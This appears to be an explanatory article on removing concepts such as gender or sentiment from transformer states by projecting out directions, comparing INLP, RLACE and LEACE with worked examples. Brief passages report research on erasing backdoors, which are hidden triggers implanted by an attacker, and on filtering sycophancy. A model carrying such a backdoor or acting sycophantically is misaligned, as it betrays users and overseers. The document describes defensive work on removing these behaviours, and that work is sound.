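# Removing a concept from a small transformer by projecting out one direction, and the concept information that remains

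## What it means to project a concept out of a transformer

Projecting out a concept direction is a method for removing information about one concept from the internal state of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The concept might be the sentiment of a film review or the gender of a person in a sentence. The internal state is a long list of numbers, and many concepts vary along a single direction in the space of such lists. The method subtracts the state's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. It takes one line of algebra and no further training. Researchers have used it to reduce gender bias, to test whether a model relies on particular information and, in 2026, to disable backdoors that an attacker had trained into a model.

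Some information about the concept usually remains after the subtraction. Small transformers are the easiest models in which to study how much remains and in what form. They range from toy models with a few layers to BERT-base and GPT-2 small, which each have 12 layers and a state of 768 numbers.

### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and many models add a second vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each computes an output and adds it:

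state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as reading from the stream through linear maps and writing to it by addition. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus every layer output so far. In a model like GPT-2, a final matrix turns the stream's last state into a score for each possible next token.

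Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports such a deletion in a four-layer model. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector into the stream, and Dao and colleagues measured what proportion of it remained at each later point, over 300 prompts. The proportion stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to about 0 in the third, where six heads wrote the vector's negative. When they subtracted the original vector from the input that determines what those heads write, the deletion largely stopped. Later layers can thus respond to what lies along a direction, so projecting that direction out can also change what those layers write.

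### Concepts as directions, and probes

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product h·v gives the position of a state h along it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small to adjectives from templated film reviews, then looked at where words from ordinary web text fell along it. Positive words were at one end, negative words at the other, and neutral words across the wide middle. For a direction computed from class averages, the positions of the most extreme words matched GPT-4's classification of their sentiment 80% of the time.

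Researchers usually test whether a state holds a concept with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on a model's internal states to predict the concept. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from learned weights w and a constant b; logistic regression, the most common kind, converts that score into a probability. Other probes are small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries. High accuracy on examples outside the probe's training set shows that the information is there, but researchers have to intervene on the state to test whether the model uses it. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of positive and negative film-review phrases and swapped only the component along a sentiment direction, at one layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. When they used a direction optimised for this purpose, the swap reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases.

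There are three common ways to obtain v:

- Average the states of examples that have the concept, average the states of those that lack it, subtract one average from the other and divide the result by its length. This is the difference of class means.
- Train a linear probe and use its weight vector w, again divided by its length.
- Choose an axis in advance and train the model to place the concept there, as Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did with the colour red in a small autoencoder.

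### The subtraction

Any state h splits into a part along v and a remainder r at right angles to it: h = av + r, with r·v = 0. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives h·v = a(v·v) + r·v. Since v has length 1, v·v = 1, and so a = h·v. The part along v is therefore (h·v)v, and subtracting it leaves

h' = h - (h·v)v

For example, a state could be h = (3, 1, 2) and the concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from h gives the edited state h' = (1.44, -1.08, 2), whose component along v is 1.44 × 0.6 - 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.

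A second state, (3.6, 1.8, 2), differs from the first by one unit of v. Its component along v is 3.6, and subtracting that component also gives (1.44, -1.08, 2). Two states that differ only along v become identical, so no probe can tell them apart afterwards. But if the third number also tends to be higher when the concept is present, the edit leaves that information in place, because the third entry of v is zero.

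The same operation can remove several directions at once by subtracting the component along each, provided the directions are at right angles to one another. *FairLangProc* (2025), which documents a Python package for fairness in language processing, gives this general form and notes that for bias there is usually only one direction.

### Editing the state or editing the weights

The formula doesn't specify where in the model to apply it. An edit at a single layer guarantees a zero component along v only at that point. If the next MLP adds (1, 1, 0) to the edited state above, the component along v becomes 1.4, and every later layer can read it.

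The obvious response is to subtract the direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does so for that reason in an 80-layer model, far larger than the small transformers above. It fits a direction at layer 40 and projects it out at all 80 layers to suppress a type of response it calls derailing. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction as a control changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions but left the behaviour in place, so disturbance alone does not explain the drop.

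Both of these are activation edits: they act while the model runs, and the user can switch them off. A weight edit makes the change permanent. Each part of a layer writes to the stream by multiplying some internal vector z by an output matrix W. Projecting the product gives Wz - (v·Wz)v, and because matrix multiplication is linear, one gets the same result by replacing the matrix once:

W' = W - v(vᵀW)

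The row vector vᵀW determines the component of W's output along v. The replacement makes this row zero, so the output has no component along v for any input z. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices that need this treatment: the token embedding, the positional embedding, and the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer. In models that add bias vectors at these points, such as GPT-2, those vectors must be projected too. If nothing added to the stream has a component along v, the sum has none either, so in GPT-2 the full weight edit produces the same states as an activation edit after every addition. In BERT, however, normalisation acts on the stream itself, rescaling each coordinate and adding a learned shift, and this can reintroduce a component along v even when no matrix writes one.

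Published weight edits often cover only some of the matrices that write to the residual stream. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) removed a 256-dimensional subspace, but only from the MLP output matrices in layers 21 to 29 of the 32-layer LLaMA 7B. Attention in those layers and everything outside them could still write gender information. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edited both the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34 to remove a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a hidden trigger in the input sets off. Anything the embedding and earlier layers write to the stream still reaches the first edited layer.

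### Word vectors, 2016 to 2019

The subtraction was applied to word vectors before it was applied to transformers. Earlier language systems relied on these vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence around it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that 300-dimensional vectors from Google News text encoded gender stereotypes, including the analogy in the title. To find a gender direction, they took ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the single direction that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then split each word vector into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. For words that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, they kept only the perpendicular part and rescaled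 it to length 1. They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally close to both members of a pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recognized that gender also affects how similar neutral words are to each other, and called this indirect bias. *Receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*.

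Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the pattern remained after the subtraction. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, measured by each word's original projection onto the difference between *he* and *she*, and excluded words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm with no access to the labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups that matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.88% after the edit, down from 98.25% before.

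The classifier recovered the sign of a projection that the edit was designed to delete. It could do so because words with similar gender leanings are also similar in many other ways. For example, *nurse* is still near *caregiver* and *teacher* after it has stopped leaning towards *she*. Gonen and Goldberg found the same effect in vectors by Zhao and colleagues (2018), where the classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had trained those vectors to 
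store gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop it.

Word vectors are simpler than a transformer because nothing happens to them between the edit and the test. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) later applied the projection to BERT, both on the final sentence vector and inside the model, including within the attention mechanism. When the edit is made inside the model, later layers can act on whatever it has left.

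### The argument for removal

The algebra establishes that the component along v is zero. To conclude that the model no longer has the concept, one needs five premises:

1. The concept lies along one direction.
2. The researcher has found that direction.
3. What no linear readout can find is absent.
4. Later layers cannot restore it.
5. Failure on a task that needs the concept shows removal.

Each can fail separately, and each failure corresponds to a different kind of leftover information. Leftover information is whatever a probe or the model itself can still recover about the concept.

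If a concept occupies several dimensions, projecting out one direction leaves the information in the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues already allowed for a gender subspace with more than one dimension. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites two cases from other work on language models: concepts of time, which form a circle, and refusal (the tendency to decline harmful requests), which fills a cone. Projecting out one axis of a circle leaves the other coordinate, which still narrows any point down to two candidates.

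If v is slightly off, projecting it out leaves part of the concept behind, even when the concept has a single direction. Let u be the true direction and let θ be the angle between u and v. A state that carries an amount a of the concept, au, becomes a(u - cos θ v), whose length is a sin θ. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, 44% of the original length remains, and a newly trained linear probe can detect it. Henry reports that the direction separating a concept's two classes keeps rotating across the layers in which the concept forms, so a v from one layer may fit poorly at another. A misplaced v also removes information that was meant to stay. Kim and colleagues found that their backdoor direction, a difference of means, overlapped with directions for refusal, and that deleting it on its own made the model more likely to produce harmful answers. They changed the edit to preserve four refusal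 directions.

The leftover concept information is nonlinear if no linear predictor can recover it. An eraser is a fixed function that removes a concept from a model's internal states. Some erasers achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor given the state can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Nonlinear information can still remain. For example, suppose that states with the concept lie far from the origin in every direction and states without it lie close to the origin. The two groups have the same average and no flat boundary separates them, but distance from the origin distinguishes them perfectly, and an MLP can approximate that distance. Gonen and Goldberg's result is consistent with nonlinear leftover information but doesn't prove it, because their classifier was nonlinear and they report no linear classifier for comparison.

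If later layers can restore the concept, information about it remains outside the edited state, or in a form from which a layer can recompute the concept. Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and related models represent sentiment at commas and names as well as at emotional words. An edit at the adjective therefore misses the copy at the comma, and attention can carry that copy forward. Subtracting the component along v at every position and layer removes copies stored along v, but not information carried along other directions.

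Task failure is the evidence closest to what most users care about, but it can mislead in two ways. A model may fail because the edit damaged something else, which projecting out a random direction as a control can help check. It may also fail one test while retaining concept information that only other tasks use. In LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues reduced the influence of occupational stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" from 0.235 to -0.005, which looks like complete removal. On WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the same edited model was still 31.5 percentage points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not, compared with 40.3 points before the edit. Dawkins and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT. Projection could reduce bias in judging whether one sentence plausibly follows another and, after further training,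 in judging whether one sentence implies another, but success on the first task did not reliably predict success on the second.

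## When a linear edit removes everything a linear readout can use

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can use nothing in a model's states to predict a concept if and only if the average state is the same for every value of that concept. For linear readouts, this gives an exact test of whether a researcher has found the right direction to project out. If the concept has two values, the only direction that works is the difference between the class means. A trained probe's weight vector usually points in a different direction.

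### The class-mean theorem

Let h be a state and let z be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear predictor computes a score s = w·h + b, and a loss L(s, z) measures how wrong the score is. Belrose and colleagues consider losses that are never negative and are convex in s, such as squared error and logistic loss. Convexity means that the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The states linearly guard the concept if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

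Write μ₁ for the average state with the concept and μ₀ for the average state without it. If both classes occur, three statements are equivalent:

- The states linearly guard the concept.
- The class means coincide: μ₁ = μ₀.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.

The last two are the same statement in different notation. If p is the proportion of examples that have the concept, then

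Cov(h, z) = p(1 - p)(μ₁ - μ₀)

and the left side is zero only when the means are equal.

To see why equal means defeat every linear predictor, take any w and b, and call the common mean μ. Convexity gives, within each class,

average loss in class z ≥ L(average score in class z, z) = L(w·μ + b, z)

The equality holds because the score is linear, so the average score is the score of the average state. That score, w·μ + b, is the same number for both classes. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than always outputting that number, and so no better than the best constant predictor.

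The converse needs only one suitable loss, such as the logistic loss. The best constant predictor has w = 0 and b chosen so that the predicted probability is p. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is E[(p - z)h], which equals -Cov(h, z). If the covariance isn't zero, moving w a small step in the direction of Cov(h, z) lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

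Projecting out a unit vector v changes the mean difference δ = μ₁ - μ₀ into δ - (δ·v)v, which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. Of the three common ways to obtain v, only using the difference of class means guarantees that the result is zero.

The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class scores -1 in nine cases out of ten and +9 in the tenth, while the other scores +1 in nine and -9 in the tenth. Both classes average zero, so the scores linearly guard the concept, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly. Logistic regression won't find this threshold, because its best weight here is zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about AUROC, a measure of how often a score ranks a positive example above a negative one. A logistic probe at chance is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, though distributions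 this lopsided are an extreme case.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally likely classes of two-dimensional states each have a Gaussian distribution. The class means differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so the shared covariance matrix is S = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best classifier is linear. Its weight vector is S⁻¹δ and its accuracy is Φ(D/2), where D² = δᵀS⁻¹δ and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here S⁻¹δ = (8/3, -4/3), which is proportional to (2, -1), and D² = 16/3, so D/2 is about 1.155 and the accuracy is 87.6%.

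The second coordinate has a weight, even though its average is the same in both classes, because subtracting half of it from the first cancels some of the noise they share. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate, along the mean difference, gets 84.1%.

Now project out the better classifier's direction. The mean difference becomes

(2, 0) - (4/5)(2, -1) = (0.4, 0.8)

All the states now lie on a line in the direction (1, 2). Along that line, the class means are √0.8 ≈ 0.894 apart and the variance is (1 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.4, so a new classifier reaches an accuracy of Φ(0.378), or 64.7%. Projecting out the mean difference instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes.

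| Direction projected out | Mean difference left | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 87.6% |
| Best classifier's, (2, -1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 64.7% |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% |

Projecting out the direction that reads the concept less well removes the concept completely. In this example, nonlinear probes can't recover it either, but only because the two classes have the same shape. That may not hold for states in a trained model.

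### INLP: repeated projection

The obvious response to the 64.7% is to train another classifier on the edited states, project out its direction too, and repeat until no classifier beats chance. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.) In the example, a second round of INLP would succeed, but only by deleting the one remaining dimension and so destroying the whole state. One projection along the mean difference would have kept half of the state.

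Real word vectors take many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

The two-Gaussian example suggests that the number of rounds instead reflects the mismatch between the classifiers' directions and the difference in class means, and is weak evidence of how many dimensions gender occupies. Two classes have only one mean difference, however many rounds the procedure takes. Each classifier's direction overlaps it partly, so each round removes part of it and leaves the rest for the next classifier.

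*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single projection along the mean difference with those 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection guarded gender about as well and disturbed the nearest neighbours of other words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words. But most of INLP's effects appeared after it had achieved linear guarding, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues thought it unlikely that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

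### RLACE: optimising against the probe

INLP removes whatever the current best classifier uses, whereas RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for the projection that most increases the next classifier's loss. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a two-player game. One player chooses the weights of a linear predictor to minimize its loss, and the other chooses a projection that removes a preset number of dimensions, k, to maximize it.

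The game has an exact solution for linear regression. If the rows of X are the states and y holds the concept's values, both centred on zero, the direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between state and concept. INLP would instead start by removing the direction of the best regressor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The two directions are the same only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

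They give no such closed-form solution for classification, and the set of projection matrices is hard to search because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. They therefore allow all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. They then alternate between gradient steps on the predictor and on the matrix.

The class-mean theorem, published a year later, makes the search unnecessary for a binary concept. A projection can at most raise the best predictor's loss to that of a constant predictor, and removing one dimension, the difference between the class means, is enough to do that.

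### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Many edits satisfy the theorem. Replacing every state with zeros does, for example. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the states least on average among all affine edits, those of the form Ph + b. Let m be the overall mean of the states, Σ their covariance matrix and c = Cov(h, z). For a scalar concept the formula is

h' = h - c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h - m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

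If Σ has no inverse, the pseudoinverse takes its place.

The edit subtracts a multiple of c. The bracketed fraction determines how much to subtract, and it depends on the state only through the state's dot product with Σ⁻¹c. For a binary concept, c is parallel to the mean difference, and Σ⁻¹c is parallel to S⁻¹δ, the best classifier's direction in the example. So the edit uses the classifier's direction to measure the concept and the mean difference to remove it, whereas plain projection uses one vector for both.

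Put the two Gaussian classes at (1, 0) and (-1, 0), so that m is zero. The separation between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, which gives Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and c is (0.5, 0). The formula reduces to

h' = (0.5h₂, h₂)

The edit replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second. The mean squared change is 1.75. Plain projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives a larger mean squared change of 2 and discards the correlation between the coordinates.

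A slanted, or oblique, projection can make a smaller change than a perpendicular one, even though a perpendicular projection moves each point to the nearest spot on a given line. This is possible because guardedness fixes only the direction in which the edit collapses the states, not the line on which they end up. In the example, LEACE's line is the one through (1, 2), the same line that the first round of INLP produces. INLP moves the points onto it perpendicularly, which leaves a difference between the classes, whereas LEACE removes that difference by moving them along the mean difference.

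The formula also leaves the overall mean m unchanged, while plain projection shifts it whenever m has a component along v. A linear probe can adjust its constant term to compensate, but the transformer's later layers can't because their weights are fixed.

Belrose and colleagues compared the three methods by removing gender from BERT's final vectors for short biographies. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender with a small edit. RLACE came close, but LEACE ran about a hundred times faster. The LEACE edit lowered the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* later derived the smallest edit among all functions of the state, affine or not. SPLINCE, from He and colleagues, adds the requirement that the edit preserve the state's covariance with a task label.

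### Concepts with more than two values

With k classes, the edit has to make all k class means equal. Their deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so at most k - 1 of them are independent, and removing k - 1 directions is always enough. Fewer will do if the deviations span fewer dimensions. For example, if the means for negative, neutral and positive reviews lie on one straight line, removing a single direction works for all three classes.

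INLP can remove far more dimensions than necessary. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, a concept with 18 classes in their data, from BERT-base one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 of the 768 over 20 rounds. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing the most common class.

INLP's surplus deletions changed the conclusion of the experiment, which tested at which layer BERT relies on part of speech. The experiment measured how much BERT's predictions of missing words got worse after the edit. LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Since INLP had deleted almost half of the state, one can't tell how much of its effect came from losing part of speech.

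Removing a numerical concept, such as a person's age, takes one direction for each number used to encode it, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. The choice of encoding matters for circular concepts such as the month, because a code from 1 to 12 gives one direction to remove, while a sine and a cosine give two.

### Gender in GPT-2

In a language model, too, a concept can remain readable after the direction a classifier used to read it is projected out. In an informal experiment on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the experimenter trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using the states between layers 23 and 24. Projecting out its weight vector reduced the accuracy of a newly trained classifier only from 95% to 90%, while projecting out one direction found with RLACE reduced it to about 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions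 was 0.6.

The experimenter also scored how strongly the model preferred the matching pronoun, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum). The score was 0.87 before any edit, 0.82 after removing the classifier's direction and 0.73 after removing the RLACE direction. After the RLACE edit, a linear probe at the edited layer did no better than chance, but the model kept 84% of its original preference. Later layers can use other information about gender, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the model has stopped using gender to choose pronouns.

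Several people objected to reading much into these numbers:

- If one boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, many others do too, and a few borderline sentences decide which one the classifier learns. Its direction may then have little to do with how the model represents gender.
- Gender comes with correlated features, such as clothing and hair, and removing one of them may change little when the others give the same answer.
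- RLACE might simply have found a good way to break the model, since almost any model will fail if one optimises a direction to disrupt it.

The last objection can be tested by flipping the sign of the component along the direction instead of deleting it. A model that is merely broken should lose its preference for the matching pronoun, whereas one that uses the direction to represent gender should start to prefer the wrong pronoun. Flipping the RLACE direction brought the score to -0.29, which supports the idea that the model uses that direction to represent gender. Flipping the classifier's direction brought it only to 0.68.

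The scores come from the same examples used to find the directions, so they are probably somewhat better than they would be on new examples. In GPT-Neo-125M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small, the classifier and RLACE directions differed in a similar way. However, values along the RLACE direction were extremely large in that model, and removing the direction harmed the model on every subject, so the objection about damage still applies there.

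### What a random direction can rule out

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran the random-direction control on 29 models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters and 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and urgency. For each concept, Henry took about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and computed the difference of means. Henry measured the outcome as separation, which is the distance between the class means at the final layer divided by the spread within the classes.

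Projecting out the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In all 472 combinations of model and concept that Henry analysed, projecting out the concept direction reduced separation more than projecting out any of the ten random directions.

This rules out the idea that any projection would have had the same effect. But the test is easy to pass, because a random unit vector in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, or about 0.13% for a state of 768 numbers. Henry therefore doesn't treat the ratio between the two reductions as an effect size. The classifier direction in GPT-2 had a squared overlap of 0.36 with the RLACE direction, hundreds of times what a random vector would have, so beating random directions can't show that v is the best choice. Training a new probe on the edited states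 is a better check.

The 472 combinations also leave out 21 in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation, most of them from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In a related test that edited several layers at once, separation went up for 12 of the 17 concepts in GPT-2 small, 10 in GPT-2 medium, and none in any other model. Henry doesn't know why. Separation is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within each class, so the edit may have shrunk the spread by a larger proportion than the distance.

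### Errors in estimating the direction

The theorem refers to true class means, but researchers only have sample averages. LEACE makes the class means equal in the sample it is fitted to, so a probe trained on those same examples must end up at chance, and its failure is uninformative. He and colleagues point out that this equality doesn't automatically extend to new data. A fair test therefore trains and scores the probe on fresh examples.

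The error can be large in Gemma-2-2b, a model of about two billion parameters. Henry reports that projecting out a difference of means fitted to 250 pairs left the concepts as decodable as before, with a score on held-out examples of 0.948 before the edit and 0.95 after. In GPT-2, the same procedure lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64.

Henry tested how reliable the directions were by splitting the pairs into halves and computing a direction from each. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.760 in gemma-2-2b and between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven other models. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a similarity of 0.76 implies that the direction fitted to all 250 pairs has a cosine of about 0.93 with the true mean difference. Projecting out the fitted direction then leaves about 37% of that difference. For the other seven models, the same calculation gives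 about 12%.

A remainder of 37% can leave decodability unchanged because a linear probe divides by the noise, as the classifier in the two-Gaussian example did. It can therefore easily detect a small difference between classes along a direction with little spread. Henry attributes the poor estimate to how the contrast between paired sentences varies in this model, which is over the equivalent of 20 to 78 axes, compared with 3 to 14 in other models.

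More data should help. A curve fitted to the split-half results predicts a similarity of 1/(1 + c/n) for n pairs, with c about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching 0.95 would take roughly 930 pairs in gemma-2-2b and 63 in GPT-2, and some of gemma-2-2b's concepts would need more than 1,200. These figures are extrapolations, and Henry has not repeated the removal with the larger samples. The split-half comparison takes little compute and requires no edit to the model, so it is worth running before interpreting a failed removal.

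Using a direction from another layer can cause a larger error. Henry measured the cosine similarity between the mean differences at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept forms. It averaged 0.285 across models and 0.103 in GPT-2 small. At a cosine of 0.285, projecting out the earlier direction at the later layer would leave 96% of the mean difference's length. Some of the apparent rotation may be noise, because estimates at the start of a stretch are less reliable. Still, one should refit the direction at each layer where it is used.

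Logistic regression reads concepts better than the difference of means does, but that does not necessarily make it safer for erasure. In a comparison on six of the models, Henry found an average AUROC on held-out examples of 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.965 for the difference of means. A minority of concepts accounted for nearly all of the gap. These scores measure only how well a direction reads a concept. In the two-Gaussian example, the direction with 87.6% accuracy was the one that failed as an eraser.

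### Guarded overall, exposed within groups

Even with perfect estimates, equal means across a whole dataset don't imply equal means in every part of it. In their INLP work, Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. In their experiments on professions, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

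One can't simply demand both kinds of protection. Let y be a binary task label and suppose that, among examples with the same y, the concept makes no difference to the average state. Call the two averages a₁ and a₀. If y = 1 for a proportion q₁ of the examples with the concept and q₀ of those without it, the overall mean difference is

μ₁ - μ₀ = (q₁ - q₀)(a₁ - a₀)

This is zero only if the task label is unrelated to the concept or if a₁ = a₀, in which case a linear readout can no longer predict the task. He and colleagues proved that this conflict exists, then demonstrated it by applying LEACE to image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four models, the removed attribute was still detectable among images with the same task label.

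### Shrinking is not deleting

Projection sets the component along v to zero. Some methods for steering a model's behaviour only shrink that component, which leaves its information available to a linear probe. If an edit multiplies the component by 0.1, a probe can recover the original value by multiplying its weight on that component by 10. A probe can undo any other nonzero factor in the same way, including the factor of -1 in the GPT-2 experiment. That edit had the largest effect on the pronouns even though it deleted no information.

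Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied a filter of this kind. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to the covariance of states in which a target behaviour is present. Its complement multiplies each principal direction of that covariance by

1/(1 + α²λ)

where λ is the variance along the direction and α is a setting called the aperture. The factor is small where the variance is large, but for any finite α it never reaches zero. The complement is therefore invertible, and every linear score on the original states has an exact equivalent on the filtered ones.

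The test covered three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and seven target concepts, such as sycophancy and humour. After each edit, a new probe was trained and then scored on questions that neither the eraser nor the probe had seen. A probe that guesses at random would score 0.5.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|
| None | .893 |
| Conceptor complement | .893 |
| LEACE, one direction | .663 |
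| One random direction | .893 |
| INLP, 20 directions | .669 |
| 20 random directions | .891 |

One direction from LEACE did as much as 20 from INLP, in line with the theorem. LEACE stopped at .663 rather than .5, which is also unsurprising because it estimated class means in a space of more than a thousand dimensions from only 120 examples.

In practice, shrinking a component can sometimes look like removing it. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which may keep them from using a very small component, and rounding errors can eventually become larger than the component. The weights in the model's later layers are fixed and can't grow to compensate, so a component that a new probe reads easily may have little effect on the model's output.

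## Concept information that survives in nonlinear form

Linear guardedness makes the average states of the classes equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. For example, states with the concept may be more spread out than states without it, or their coordinates may be correlated differently. *Representation Surgery* (2024), which studies affine edits of model states, notes that matching the class means leaves the covariances unchanged.

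If the two classes have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, projecting out v with P = I - vvᵀ turns their difference into P(Σ₁ - Σ₀)Pᵀ. This removes only the part of the difference that involves v, so any difference in directions orthogonal to v remains.

### Two examples

Suppose that, after the projection, two equally common classes differ only along one remaining coordinate x. Both have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 without the concept and 3 with it. The most accurate rule picks whichever class has the higher density at x. The densities are equal where

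exp(-x²/2) = (1/3) exp(-x²/18)

Taking logarithms gives 4x²/9 = ln 3, so |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "the concept is present if |x| is above 1.57" is right for 60.0% of the states with the concept and 88.4% of those without it, an average of 74.2%.

Logistic regression gives x a weight of zero and has an accuracy of 50%. Other linear readouts can do better, because linear guardedness limits loss, not accuracy. For example, predicting the wide class whenever x is above 1.57 has an accuracy of 62.1%, because it catches that class's extreme high values.

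In the second example, the concept depends on a combination of two coordinates. Let h₁ and h₂ each be 1 or -1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the concept be present when they have the same sign. This is the exclusive-or problem with its labels reversed. Both classes have mean (0, 0), and neither coordinate alone gives any information about the concept, but the product h₁h₂ determines it exactly. A straight line can reach at most 75% accuracy, by separating one of the four points from the other three, but logistic regression again gives both coordinates a weight of zero.

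A transformer's own layers can compute both of these nonlinear rules. An MLP multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. If that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two hidden units are enough for the first example:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) = |x|

Replacing x with h₁ + h₂ solves the second problem, because |h₁ + h₂| is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, but GELU(x) + GELU(-x) also grows with |x|. Attention is nonlinear too. Its scores multiply a linear function of one position's activations by a linear function of another's, so when a position attends to itself, the score can contain h₁h₂.

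If an MLP writes |x| to the residual stream along a new direction, the two classes average about 0.80 and 2.39 along that direction. A linear probe can then recover the concept with 74% accuracy, even though the concept was linearly guarded before the MLP.

### When the guarantee covers a downstream classifier

People often erase a concept from a model's states and then train a classifier on the edited states for another task. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether that classifier's predictions can reveal the erased concept. A log-linear model converts linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does for two classes and softmax does for more.

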